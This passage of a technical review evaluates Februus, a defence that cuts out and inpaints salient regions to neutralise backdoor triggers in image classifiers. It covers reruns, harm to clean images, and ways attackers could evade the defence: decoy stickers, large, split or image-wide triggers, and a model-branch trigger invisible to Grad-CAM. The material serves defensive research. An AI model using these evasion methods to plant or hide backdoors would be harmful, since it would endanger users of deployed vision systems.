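In every row, the model's accuracy on repaired images is within 0.71 points of its accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell by about 1.5 points when they went through the same repair. The attack success rates evidently exclude images from the target class, since the CIFAR-10 rate would otherwise be about 10%.

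These results date from 2020 and come from small classifiers with at most 170 classes. Doan and colleagues stamped the triggers onto the test images digitally, so every sticker was perfectly sharp and equally bright. A real sticker on a road sign will be tilted, shaded or blurred. This might weaken the backdoor but might also make the saliency map less precise, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

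### Reruns by other researchers

Other teams have confirmed that Februus weakens ordinary patch backdoors, though usually with worse results than the original paper reported. Doan and colleagues made such tests easier by releasing their code and ten backdoored models. However, Do and colleagues found no script for training the GAN, so they used OpenCV's inpainting in their version of Februus. Sun and colleagues had the released GANs but could not run the defence on ImageNet because none of the GANs covered that dataset. A rerun of Februus on new data may therefore test a different method of restoring the image.

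Sun and colleagues' rerun is the most informative because it keeps the original GANs and varies the network. They had trouble with plain Grad-CAM on deeper networks, so they replaced it with Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, which weights gradients more heavily where the feature is more active. They chose the best layer for each network and, for each attack, the threshold (0.6, 0.7 or 0.8) that gave the best combined accuracy on clean and triggered images. A real defender has no triggered images to use in choosing a threshold, so this method of selection favours Februus.

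The table gives the attack success rate after repair, followed by restored accuracy.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy without defence | XGrad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the design Doan and colleagues used | 91.3% | 2.7% / 90.0% | 1.5% / 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 11.0% / 83.9% | 6.1% / 88.4% |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 38.0% / 50.9% | 14.6% / 73.9% |
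| Faces, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 0.2% / 93.6% | 1.1% / 92.8% |
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 95.5% | 5.8% / 89.5% | 5.9% / 89.4% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 17.7% / 75.6% | 16.1% / 77.1% |

The first row comes close to the original result. On the traffic signs, restored accuracy was at most 73.9%, compared with 96.64% in the original. The small size of the triggers, which were squares one to three pixels wide, may explain part of the gap.

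For VGG-16 on faces, the attack success rate of about 16% falls between Doan and colleagues' 0% and Zhou and colleagues' 92.83%. The triggers differed in all three experiments, so the poor results cannot be due to the network alone. But Grad-CAM also did poorly on VGG-16 in Lin and colleagues' overlap tests, so a defender using that network should expect problems.

Averages also hide large differences between triggers. Sun and colleagues tried five small icons as triggers on the ResNet-50 face model. Februus removed four of them almost completely, but about 29% of attacks with the fifth still succeeded, which accounts for nearly all of the 5.8% average in the table.

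Because Sun and colleagues used the original GANs, most of these failures probably come from masks that missed part of the trigger. Their threshold tests on CIFAR-10 point the same way. For a white square of 3 by 3 pixels and Grad-CAM++, they report:

| Threshold | Attack success rate after repair | Restored accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.7 | 19.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.8 | 46.7% | 49.9% |

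All three rows used the same restorer and differed only in the size of the removed region. The figures also help clarify the direction of Februus's sensitivity parameter, since a higher number removes less, at least in Sun and colleagues' implementation. Grad-CAM++ did better than XGrad-CAM on the small triggers. This gives some support to the idea that Grad-CAM++ suits triggers covering few cells, although Sun and colleagues did not compare it with plain Grad-CAM.

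Two more papers reran Februus on ordinary backdoors. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 6.6%, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.8%. The drop in attack success broadly agrees with the original result, but the 7.3-point loss of accuracy does not, since the original calibration allows a loss of less than 2%. *HaS-Nets* (2020) also found that Februus removed a typical visible trigger. It adds that a GAN cannot rebuild an image when the map highlights most of it, because too few original pixels remain to guide it.

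Source-specific backdoors, like the one Tang and colleagues used against SentiNet, are harder to repair. Doan and colleagues built one into their face model with 50 of the 170 people as sources. Februus lowered the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a restored accuracy of 83.61%. *CASSOCK* (2022) tested a similar backdoor on 1,000 triggered images for each of six models and got lower repair rates, 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and 57.2% on German traffic signs. A likely reason is that the prediction depends on both the sticker and the sign it is on, so the saliency map may spread over both. The mask can then miss part of the sticker or remove part of the sign.

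The repair rate fell to 11.3% and 12.6% when *CASSOCK* made the trigger from ordinary features of the target class. A piece of a speed limit sign, for example, looks natural in a picture of a traffic sign, so a generator could paint something like it when filling the removed region. *CASSOCK* attributes the drop to disruption of both Grad-CAM and the GAN, but does not separate the two effects. It also describes Februus as sensitive to the trigger's location, whereas Doan and colleagues report that moving the trigger made no difference in their tests.

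Recent work on inpainting doesn't settle these disagreements. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) compares its method with three other defences but not with Februus, and Popovici's thesis concerns a different kind of attack. The reruns suggest that the original figures show what Februus can achieve when the mask fits the trigger well. A defender should measure restored accuracy on their own network before relying on similar results.

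### Run time

On an RTX 2080 graphics card, Doan and colleagues found that Februus took an average of 6.32 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, 6.49 and 8.01 milliseconds on the two traffic-sign tasks, and 29.86 milliseconds on faces. They compare these times with a limit of about 100 milliseconds for self-driving cars. The times are for single cropped images, so a camera frame with five signs would take about five times as long unless the system processes the signs together.

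A diffusion model would take many times longer than that limit. Interpolation would stay within it, but it took 20 milliseconds on the computer used in *Beyond Small Patches*, so it is not obviously faster than the GAN. Much of the difference in timing could come from the hardware and the size of the images.

Doan and colleagues also state that Februus is around 800 times faster than SentiNet. They give SentiNet's time for "the same task" as 23.3 seconds. That is about 780 times Februus's 29.86 milliseconds for face recognition, so they probably mean that task. Their figure for SentiNet is far above Chou and colleagues' own estimate of 2.5 seconds, and above the 4.9 seconds they measured on an older graphics card. Guo and colleagues give only three times the model's ordinary running time.

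Doan and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 23.3 seconds. Running SentiNet's 600 or so classifications one at a time, at 35 milliseconds each, would take 21 seconds, and selective search would add about 2. The total nearly matches theirs, but this explanation is only a guess. Guo and colleagues' figure may count steps rather than seconds. The disagreement remains unresolved without a test of both defences on the same machine. By Chou and colleagues' figure of 4.9 seconds, Februus would be about 160 times faster on faces, partly because it ran on a newer graphics card.

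## Measuring and limiting the removal of benign content

Februus removes a region from every image, and nearly all the images that reach a deployed classifier are clean. A defender may run it for years without encountering an attack, so its main drawback is its effect on clean images.

### Three kinds of harm

A false removal does the least harm when it leaves the prediction unchanged, as when the defence repaints part of a clean stop sign and the model still classifies it as a stop sign. This doesn't affect how a car drives, but it matters when someone needs the image itself. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) also defends models that enlarge images, where any altered detail ends up in the output.

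Removing content can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, as when the model classifies a repaired stop sign as a warning sign. A system that rejects suspicious inputs causes a third kind of harm when it rejects a clean sign that the model would have classified correctly.

No published figure counts all three separately.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of Februus | Correct predictions lost, minus wrong ones put right | Removals that change no prediction; errors offset by corrections |
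| False alarm rate of SentiNet | Clean inputs flagged | How many of them the model would still classify correctly after a repair |
| Clean accuracy of CETF | Probably misclassified and rejected inputs together | How many there are of each |
| Artefact ratio in *Beyond Small Patches* | Clean images with visible damage | Changed predictions |

In their comparison, Zhou and colleagues report that STRIP, the detector that blends images, lowered clean accuracy on traffic signs from 99.97% to 77.66%. STRIP flags images but never alters them, so the drop must come from counting flagged clean images as errors. The entry for CETF presumably counts them the same way.

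Visible damage to an image is a poor indicator of whether its prediction has changed. *Beyond Small Patches* reports an artefact ratio of about 3% on CIFAR-10 and an average loss of 6 points of clean accuracy. If these figures come from comparable runs, at least half of the newly misclassified images had no recorded damage.

### Februus on clean images

Doan and colleagues measured the accuracy of their four backdoored models on clean images, with and without Februus. Multiplying the drop in accuracy by the size of each test set gives the net extra errors below.

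| Dataset | Test images | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Net extra errors | Restored accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 61 | 90.08% |
| GTSRB, German signs | 12,630 | 96.78% | 95.13% | 208 | 96.64% |
| BTSR, Belgian signs | 2,534 | 97.04% | 95.60% | 36 | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2, faces | 12,322 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 9 | 91.78% |

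They describe the benign inputs as unaffected, apart from small variations in performance. That is fair for the faces, but the sign classifiers made few mistakes to begin with. On the German signs, errors rose by about half, from about 407 to 615, and the Belgian signs show nearly the same proportional increase. All four losses are under the 2% that the calibration allows, so a defender who checks only that limit would not notice the increase in errors.

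Even 208 may be too low. Let $B$ be the number of clean images that the model classifies correctly without the defence and wrongly with it, and let $C$ be the number that go the other way. Accuracy reveals only the difference:

$$B-C=208$$

Removal sometimes corrects a wrong prediction. If a bright patch of background misled the model, the map may highlight that patch, and painting over it may help. The model had about 407 errors to correct, so the number of corrected predictions, $C$, lies between 0 and 407, and the number of broken ones, $B$, lies between 208 and 615. A defence that broke 615 correct predictions could have the same accuracy loss of 1.65 points as one that broke 208.

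Averaging over classes also hides damage. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) studied defences that alter the model rather than the input. In one case, with 100 classes of small photographs, the repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

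Their arithmetic applies just as well to repaired inputs. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test images, and its accuracy either gains $G_c$ or loses $D_c$, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_cG_c-\sum_c w_cD_c$$

A drop in one class's accuracy may not show in overall accuracy if other classes improved or the class is small. For example, accuracy on a class with 60 of the 12,630 German traffic sign test images could fall from 100% to 0% and lower overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

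### Why clean signs fare worse than stickered ones

On the German signs, the model classified 96.64% of the repaired stickered images correctly but only 95.13% of the clean ones. The gap on the Belgian signs is about as large. This seems odd, because adding a sticker and then repairing the image shouldn't make a sign easier to recognise.

The likely reason is where the map peaks. When a sign has a Post-it note on it, the map peaks on the note, so the defence mostly removes the note. On a clean sign, the map probably peaks on whatever identifies the sign, such as the digits of a speed limit, and the defence removes that instead. This is an inference, because Doan and colleagues did not measure where the masks fell on clean images.

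Their further tests on faces fit it fairly well. They planted four more elaborate backdoors in the face model and again ran clean photographs through Februus.

| Backdoor in the face model | Clean accuracy without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus | Restored accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers, same target | 91.87% | 90.56% | 91.28% |
| Several triggers, each with its own target | 91.87% | 91.02% | 91.80% |
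| Trigger in several pieces | 91.81% | 91.36% | 91.42% |
| Trigger that works only on chosen people | 90.72% | 89.60% | 83.61% |

In the first three rows, triggered faces again did better than clean ones, though only slightly in the third. The last row is an exception because Februus failed to stop many of the attacks.

The table also shows that the harm to clean images depends on the backdoor. The loss was 0.07 points with the simple backdoor and between 0.45 and 1.31 points with these four, although all the photographs came from the same dataset. A loss of 0.07 points is about 9 faces, and a loss of 1.31 points is about 161.

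Coarse maps may explain some of the difference between datasets. Judging by the published network designs, the last convolutional layer has 4 by 4 cells for the German signs, 7 by 7 for the Belgian signs, 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10 and 14 by 14 for faces. The losses fall in the same order, from 1.65 points to 0.07. On the 4 by 4 map, a single cell covers a sixteenth of the picture, enough to remove most of a digit. But there are only four datasets, they differ in content and threshold, and the elaborate face backdoors caused larger losses on what was presumably the same 14 by 14 grid.

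In reruns, accuracy on clean images fell further, by as much as 23 points when Zhou and colleagues tested traffic signs. They blame the inpainting network, which cannot always repaint the removed region accurately. Lowering the threshold removes more triggers, but Sun and colleagues found that it generally also reduced accuracy on clean images. A small loss of clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a defense unless the same threshold also stops the attack.

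### The inputs most at risk

Removing benign content is a particular concern when classes differ in one small detail. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ in a single digit, so the saliency map should peak there, and the inpainting model cannot reliably restore the digit once it has been cut out. A stop sign would be easier to recognise after a cut of the same size because its shape and colour also identify it.

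Masking can remove a small object entirely. Each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers about 2% of the picture, so a mask of three or four cells may cover the whole of a distant sign. Traffic systems usually crop each sign out of the camera picture first, so that it fills the frame. However, Doan and colleagues cite one such system whose crops range from 13 to 250 pixels, and a 13-pixel sign contains little detail even before masking.

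A third risk is that the model relies on a spurious cue. Suppose a model has learned to recognise warning signs partly by the trees behind them. The map may peak on the trees, and removing them could change the prediction even though the sign is intact. Warning signs in towns, with no trees behind them, would be unaffected, so the harm would fall on one group of images within the class. The transplant test could also flag a strong cue of this sort as a trigger, since pasting the trees onto other pictures might make the model classify those as warning signs too.

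The size of these effects is unknown. Doan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and *Beyond Small Patches* all report clean accuracy only as a total, and there seem to be no published figures by class or group for defences that cut out salient regions. The closest substitute is SentiNet's road-sign test, but all 145 of its clean images were stop signs, so the false alarm rate of 13.1% applies only to that class. The rate for speed limit or warning signs may be higher or lower.

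### Most flagged inputs are clean

A defender can spare most clean images by testing first and removing only what the test flags. How many of the flagged inputs actually carry a trigger depends heavily on how rare triggers are. For a detection rate $d$, a false alarm rate $a$ and a share $p$ of triggered inputs,

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{dp}{dp+a(1-p)}$$

Chou and colleagues measured a 98.5% detection rate and a 4.8% false alarm rate for SentiNet on ImageNet. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a million inputs include 100 triggered ones, and at these rates SentiNet would flag 98 or 99 of them. It would also flag about 48,000 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about 0.2% of the flagged inputs would carry a trigger.

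Those rates come from adversarial patches on a classifier without a backdoor, so they are only a rough guide to backdoor triggers. The best backdoor result, for the trojaned face recogniser, would raise the share to nearly 4%. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and an attacker can change it locally, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign so that every passing car encounters the trigger.

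For half of the flagged inputs to be real attacks, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. A detector would have to process about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is that low. None of SentiNet's tests on still photographs used more than 400 clean images.

### Always removing or testing first

Suppose a model receives a million images of traffic signs, 100 of them with stickers. The table applies Februus's results on the German signs and SentiNet's ImageNet rates for the test to this case. Because these results come from different models and attacks, the table only illustrates the tradeoff.

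| | Always remove | Remove only after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Net extra errors on clean signs | About 16,500 | About 790 |
| Stickered signs that keep their trigger | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The figure of 790 is based on the assumption that flagged clean signs are still classified correctly after removal as often as other clean signs are. The true rate for flagged signs is probably lower, because the transplant test tends to flag regions that contain a small but complete sign. But removing regions only from flagged images can't break more correct predictions than removing them from every image, as long as the masks are the same, because it makes the same cuts on fewer images.

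Testing first avoids about 15,700 ordinary errors but allows one or two successful attacks. With these numbers, always removing would be better only if one attack did as much harm as roughly 10,000 ordinary errors. If one sign in a hundred carried a sticker, that figure would fall to about 100. Some ordinary errors are as dangerous as an attack, because mistaking a clean stop sign for a speed limit sign has the same consequences as mistaking one with a sticker.

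The comparison by Zhou and colleagues also supports testing first. CETF, which does this, lost less than 1 point of clean accuracy on each of their three models, while Februus lost between about 6 and 23. If they counted rejected images as errors, repairing those images instead would have corrected some of the errors and made CETF's losses even smaller.

However, a defence that removes regions only from inputs flagged by a test will miss any trigger the test misses. Tang and colleagues' source-specific trigger made SentiNet nearly useless, so a removal step that relied on it would rarely have run on images containing the trigger. Februus, which applies removal to every input, still stopped most attacks of that kind on faces. An attacker who knows about the test will choose a trigger that passes it, and the 98.5% used in the calculation will no longer apply.

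Yu and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean images from the task and so cannot calibrate a detection threshold. SemPurify therefore processes every input without testing it first.

SemPurify limits the damage to benign content during restoration. It blurs the whole image and redraws it with a diffusion model, guided by tags and finer features from a separate image-tagging model. The defender has to trust that this second model has no backdoor. In an example from the paper, a trigger makes the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model still lists a church, a tower and a spire, and no dog. Using a separate model avoids the danger of prompting the diffusion model with the backdoored classifier's own output. It might help less with traffic signs, because a tag such as "sign" fits both an 80 and a 30 speed limit sign, unless the finer features preserve the digits.

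A defender can repair every image and keep the repaired version only if the prediction changes. This prevents some visible damage, but it gives exactly the same predictions as always using the repaired version, so it doesn't improve accuracy on clean images. When the prediction stays the same, either version gives the same result, and when it changes, the defender uses the repaired one. *Beyond Small Patches* also checks for a changed prediction, but notes that removing content the task needs can cause one too, so it leaves large regions alone.

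### Decoys

An attacker could also try to make the defence erase the stop sign by adding something to the scene. The attacker would not need a working trigger, or even a backdoor, to do this.

A bright, eye-catching object is probably the wrong choice for an attacker who wants the defence to remove benign content. Suppose a clean stop sign has the saliency map $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.4&0.1\end{pmatrix}$. At a threshold of 0.7, the defence removes the top left quarter. If the attacker adds an object that raises the bottom right value to 2, dividing by the new maximum gives $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$, and the defence removes only the object.

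A decoy that weakens the strongest evidence would work better. If a small sticker halves the value in the top left, the rescaled map becomes $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}$, and the defence removes three quarters of the image. Limiting the mask's total area would reduce this risk but would also let large triggers through.

No one seems to have published a measurement of a deliberate decoy. In the closest test, Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it trigger on the German traffic signs until it covered 25% of the image. Februus still held the attack success rate to 1.93%, but the model classified only 80.61% of the repaired images correctly. Those errors help an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. However, the sticker itself hides part of the sign, so the accuracy figure does not show how much of the loss the defence caused.

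Chou and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could move the region that Grad-CAM highlights. Noise added to the whole image could make Grad-CAM highlight any region they chose, but when they confined the noise to one patch, the highlighted area stayed near that patch. They show this only on example images. If it holds generally, a sticker beside a stop sign can't easily make the defense remove part of the sign, but a sticker on the sign itself might.

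Doan and colleagues repeated the whole-image attack and found that noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM also stopped the trigger from working. This result is less reassuring against decoys, because an attacker who only wants the sign erased doesn't need the trigger to work. But an attacker who can alter every pixel can usually fool the classifier directly.

The attacker's task is much easier when the system rejects flagged inputs, because the attacker can use anything the detector flags, including the trigger itself. A few stickers along a road would prevent every passing car from getting a usable reading of the signs.

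### A test protocol for clean inputs

A defender can measure most of this with labelled clean images and two models, the suspect model and one with the same architecture trained on trusted data. The images should be separate from those used to choose the threshold.

1. **Count changed predictions in both directions.** Classify each image with and without the defence. Report the correct predictions that became wrong and the wrong ones that became correct as separate numbers, and also count changes from one wrong class to another.
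2. **Report accuracy by class.** For each class, record how far accuracy fell. Song and colleagues suggest giving the worst class and a summary of the most affected classes alongside the overall figure. They found that the classes that suffered varied from one repair to another, so checking a few chosen in advance is not enough. In a class with 60 images, each image is worth 1.7 points, and the worst class will look bad partly by chance. Splitting the results by object size, and by any cue that the model is known to rely on, would cover the other groups at risk.
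3. **Measure the area removed.** Record what share of each image the mask covers and, where the data include object outlines, what share of the object. Then repeat the repair with masks of the same size and shape in random places. If random masks do as much harm, the inpainting is probably at fault. If they do much less, the harm comes from cutting out the content that matters most.
4. **Follow the flagged images.** For a defence that tests first, give the false alarm rate for each class and say how many of the flagged clean images the model classifies correctly after repair. Rejected images need a count of their own.
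5. **Repeat everything on the uncompromised model.** Most models that a defender protects probably have no backdoor, and on those every removal is a false one. Doan and colleagues ran Februus only on backdoored models. SentiNet's 4.8% does come from a clean classifier, but it counts flagged images and not broken predictions. The clean loss on faces ranged from 0.07 to 1.31 points depending on the backdoor, so neither end of that range is a safe estimate for a model without one.

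## Testing against large, scattered and invisible triggers

The flower triggers in the original Februus tests covered 2% and 6% of the image. An attacker can enlarge a trigger, split it, tie it to one class or spread it over the whole image. Each change makes a different part of the procedure harder.

### Large triggers

Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on the German traffic signs in steps. No attacks survived Februus until the note reached its largest size, a quarter of the image, when 1.93% did. Restored accuracy began to fall earlier, once the note covered more than 14% of the image (about 12 by 12 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture), and was down to 80.61% at the largest size.

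If both figures describe the same images, about 17% of the signs with the largest note got a wrong label other than the attacker's. The map found the note, but the inpainting network could not rebuild what was underneath. Doan and colleagues do not report a clean network's accuracy on signs with a harmless note of the same size, which one would need to separate out the harm done by the note itself.

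A trigger can also be too large for the map to locate fully, as Zhou and colleagues suspected when Februus failed on their VGG-16 face recogniser. The German sign network's map has only 4 by 4 cells, so a note covering a quarter of the picture fills about four of them, and a mask made of whole cells tends to cover the entire note. A finer map can pick out the middle of a large trigger and miss the rest. That might explain the networks' different results, but nobody has tested the same large trigger on both.

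Doan and colleagues argue that a trigger of this size is too conspicuous to use in the real world. This is reasonable for road signs, where a driver or maintenance crew would notice the trigger, but less convincing when an attacker uploads images to an automated service and no person looks at them.

### Several pieces and several copies

A backdoored model can respond to several triggers. Doan and colleagues trained a face model to respond to either of two flag badges, and Februus cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.01%. When several triggers each had their own target person, the rate after Februus was 0.04%. These attacks hardly test the saliency map, because each image still contains only one trigger to locate.

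A trigger split into pieces is harder for the defence to handle, but the attack success rate after repair was 0.32%. When Chou and colleagues put two adversarial patches in an image, SentiNet found both 97.4% of the time.

Februus did much worse on Zhou and colleagues' faces with several flags, where 28.5% of attacks still worked with two flags and 50.9% with three. Each of those flags is a complete trigger, so Februus had to remove all of them, whereas a trigger in pieces may stop working once one piece is gone. Doan and colleagues do not say whether a single piece could activate their backdoor, so their 0.32% may come from an easier task.

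Februus fails on images with several flags more often than independent misses would explain. It missed a single flag at a random position 3.48% of the time. If it missed each flag independently at that rate, at least one of two flags would survive in about 6.8% of images, and at least one of three in about 10.1%. This comparison assumes that Zhou and colleagues used the same model and settings for all three tests. The excess probably occurs because the map is scaled to its strongest peak, which can leave the weaker flags below the threshold.

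The defender could run the defence again on the repaired image. With the strongest flag gone, the next strongest would become the peak of the new map. Doan and colleagues report results only for a single run, so the benefit of a second one is unknown. Each extra run would cut another piece out of every clean image, unless the defender stopped once the prediction no longer changed.

### Triggers that work only on certain classes

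A source-specific trigger can be a small, ordinary sticker, but the prediction depends on both the sticker and the object that carries it. On faces, 15.24% of such attacks still succeeded after Februus processed the images.

Restored accuracy in this test was 83.61%, but it was probably measured on a wider set of people than the attack success rate. If both covered the same photographs, the model would have had to recognise 98.6% of the 84.76% that escaped the target label, yet its accuracy on clean photographs was only 90.72%. If it recognised the escaped photographs at that lower rate, restored accuracy for the people under attack would be about 77%.

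The attack was also a mild example of its kind, because a trigger meant to work only on photographs of 50 people also worked on up to 17.7% of photographs of others. The equivalent figure for Tang and colleagues' attack on traffic signs was 4.7%. Doan and colleagues note that they could have reduced the 15.24% further, but with some loss of accuracy.

In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) place a faint square in the middle of a single object, so that the caption misidentifies a stop sign as a right-turn sign but describes the rest of the scene correctly. The square covers at most 16 by 16 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, or 0.4% of the area, and changes each colour value by at most 20 of 255 levels.

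When Fan and colleagues tried a BadNets-style patch, it changed the object's name in only 0.65% of cases, so they instead computed a pattern that makes the source object's features resemble the target's. This trigger's position would hinder a removal defence as much as its faintness. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers about five times the trigger's area, so even a perfectly aimed cut would remove the middle of the sign. None of the defences Fan and colleagues name cuts out a salient region.

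### Why cutting a quarter leaves most of a spread trigger

If a trigger's signal covers the image evenly, removing a quarter of the image leaves three quarters of the signal. The attack can still succeed if the original trigger outweighed the image's real content strongly enough.

Let the trigger add $T$ to the target class's score and let the stop sign add $C$ to the score for "stop", both evenly over the image. The attack works while $T$ is larger than $C$. Removing a share $r$ of the image leaves $(1-r)T$ of the trigger. The sign loses the same share, but inpainting gives back a fraction $q$ of what it lost. The model returns to "stop" when

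$$(1-r)\,T<(1-r+qr)\,C$$

Writing $R$ for $T/C$, this becomes

$$r>\frac{R-1}{R-1+q}$$

| Trigger's strength relative to the sign, $R$ | Share to remove if inpainting recovers half the lost evidence | Share to remove if it recovers everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 75% |

Removing a quarter of the picture therefore stops a trigger only if it barely outweighs the evidence for the true class. The larger shares in the table are also optimistic because they assume that inpainting can recover half the evidence for a stop sign, which no model could do from the remaining 14% of the picture.

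The map would not help choose the quarter. An even signal gives a nearly flat map, such as $\begin{pmatrix}0.95&1\\0.90&0.97\end{pmatrix}$. A threshold of 0.7 masks the entire image, so the GAN has no unmasked pixels to work from. Raising the threshold to 0.96 selects the two right-hand cells, but they differ only slightly from the others, and the difference might come from a cloud in the background.

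A map that peaks on the sign, as it would in a clean image, is worse still. Suppose the mask removes a quarter of the image that holds 80% of the evidence for "stop", and inpainting recovers half of that evidence. The sign then keeps 60% of its evidence, while a trigger spread evenly across the image keeps 75%, so the repair has made the trigger stronger relative to the sign.

### Measurements on spread triggers

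The calculation assumes that each part of the trigger adds the same amount of evidence, but real networks may not work that way. If a network relies on a few details of an overlay, removing those details would be enough. If it has learned to respond to any fragment, almost the whole trigger must be removed.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much of an overlay or warp must be removed from an incoming image and inpainted before the backdoor stops working. Yang and colleagues came closest with a pixel-replacement test on a half-transparent watermark, but they report the results only as curves. The trimmed triggers from Cognitive Distillation suggest that much of a trigger is unnecessary for planting a backdoor, but this evidence doesn't cover activating one.

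There is not even a rough figure for warps. Inpainting might weaken a warp slightly, but only inside the masked region, where a model trained on normal pictures would tend to draw straight edges in place of bent ones.

Nguyen and Tran ran a related test of how well their trigger survives when the whole image is degraded. They smoothed triggered CIFAR-10 images or reduced the number of colour levels, both for an attack with one target class and for one in which the target is always the class after the true one. Each cell below gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

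| Change to the image | One target class | Target is the next class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% / 99.3% | 94.5% / 93.2% |
| Smoothing, window of 3 pixels | 69.3% / 99.6% | 68.4% / 66.6% |
| Smoothing, window of 5 pixels | 35.2% / 99.7% | 34.8% / 35.3% |
| Colours cut to 3 bits | 85.8% / 98.8% | 86.6% / 85.4% |
| Colours cut to 1 bit | 22.9% / 89.9% | 28.2% / 25.2% |

The seemingly decisive results in the middle column could overstate how well the attack works. A model that can no longer recognize a blurred image must still output some class, which may be the target class. Nguyen and Tran do not report how often the model assigned blurred clean images to that class.

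The last column is better evidence. The model must recognise the true class before it can name the next one, so the attack cannot succeed much more often than the model recognises the true class. The two rates were almost exactly equal, so the trigger survived smoothing nearly every time the object did. Blurring an image enough to disable this trigger would leave little for the model to classify. A mild, uniform clean-up of the whole image is therefore an unpromising substitute for cutting out part of it.

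### Sample-specific triggers

Nguyen and Tran's trigger differs from image to image. One network generates the pattern and another sets its position. The resulting trigger is visible and, as they acknowledge, unnatural. Grad-CAM located the fixed triggers of three earlier attacks, but on Nguyen and Tran's backdoored traffic signs it highlighted a wide area. They suggest this happens because the model has to match the trigger to the image, which makes the two equally important to the prediction.

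From this they conclude that the attack avoids any defence based on inspecting the network. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps. They discuss Februus but did not run it. To represent defences that work at prediction time, they chose STRIP, which does not use saliency maps.

Their explanation could even favour removal. If the backdoor depends on the trigger fitting the picture, repainting part of the picture might spoil the fit, even if the mask misses the trigger. But the trigger still worked after heavy smoothing, so the match evidently tolerates some damage. An afternoon of tests with the released code would probably show which effect is stronger.

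The steganographic noise of Li and colleagues is a harder case because it covers the whole image. Their section on resistance to SentiNet also consists of heatmaps, on which Grad-CAM "fails to detect trigger regions", but it is unclear what successful detection would look like for a trigger that fills the image. They also describe SentiNet as comparing the heatmaps of different images, omitting the transplant test it uses to reach its decision. That test might have caught the version of the attack used on faces, because noise made for one face nearly always worked on another.

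Still, removal will probably fail here, because the triggers evidently work without any object in the picture. Li and colleagues added their triggers to pictures made of random pixels, and the attack succeeded on 100% of them with the object classifier and 99.9% with the face classifier. If a mask removed the stop sign but left the noise around it, the noise could still produce the attacker's label.

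(The faint corner square that Grad-CAM did find appears in their comparison as a "Blended Attack". Other papers often use that name for an overlay on the whole image, so the result is easy to misread.)

### Triggers hidden in features and in pixel values

Some attacks make the map look normal by building the trigger out of what the image already contains. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, runs a clean image through the victim's pretrained network and takes the last feature maps. A small attention module rescales them so that strong features become stronger and weak ones weaker. An encoder then redraws the image to match the rescaled features $t$ while staying close to the original $x$, by minimising

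$$\lambda_1\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda_2\|t-\hat t\|^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the redrawn image and $\hat t$ its own feature maps. The attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images in three datasets.

The triggered images gave heatmaps centred on the main object, much like those of clean images, and Chen presents this as resistance to Februus. But nobody cut out the highlighted region, inpainted it and classified the result, and the outcome is hard to guess. The mask would remove the main object, where the exaggerated features are strongest, so the attack might well fail. Accuracy on the inpainted images would probably suffer too, because the main object would be gone. The default network was also a VGG-16, and Grad-CAM had trouble with that architecture even when the trigger was a plain square.

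There also seem to be no removal results for semantic triggers in the ordinary sense, such as green cars or a striped wall behind the car.

The clearest example of a normal-looking saliency map that proves little is in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The attacker adds a branch to a finished ResNet-18 that runs from the input straight to the output of the average pooling layer. The branch scales each colour value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 10,000, rounds it and counts how many results are even. In an ordinary image, about half are. To plant the trigger, the attacker changes colour values by at most 1 level out of 255 until nearly all the results are even.

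If $N$ is the count of even values, the branch outputs

$$A=e^{\alpha(N-\beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ controls the steepness and $\beta$ is the count needed for activation. Below $\beta$ the output is practically zero, and above it the output swamps the network's own features. On CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to all images of five of the ten classes reduced accuracy from 81% to 41%, so the model got nearly every triggered image wrong. (It gives a wrong answer, but the attacker does not choose which.)

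Ma and colleagues show that Grad-CAM maps look alike with and without the trigger, and they attribute this to the trigger's subtlety. A better explanation is that Grad-CAM is computed from the feature maps of the convolutional layers, and the branch the trigger works through bypasses all of them. A bright yellow sticker that worked through the same branch would also be absent from the map.

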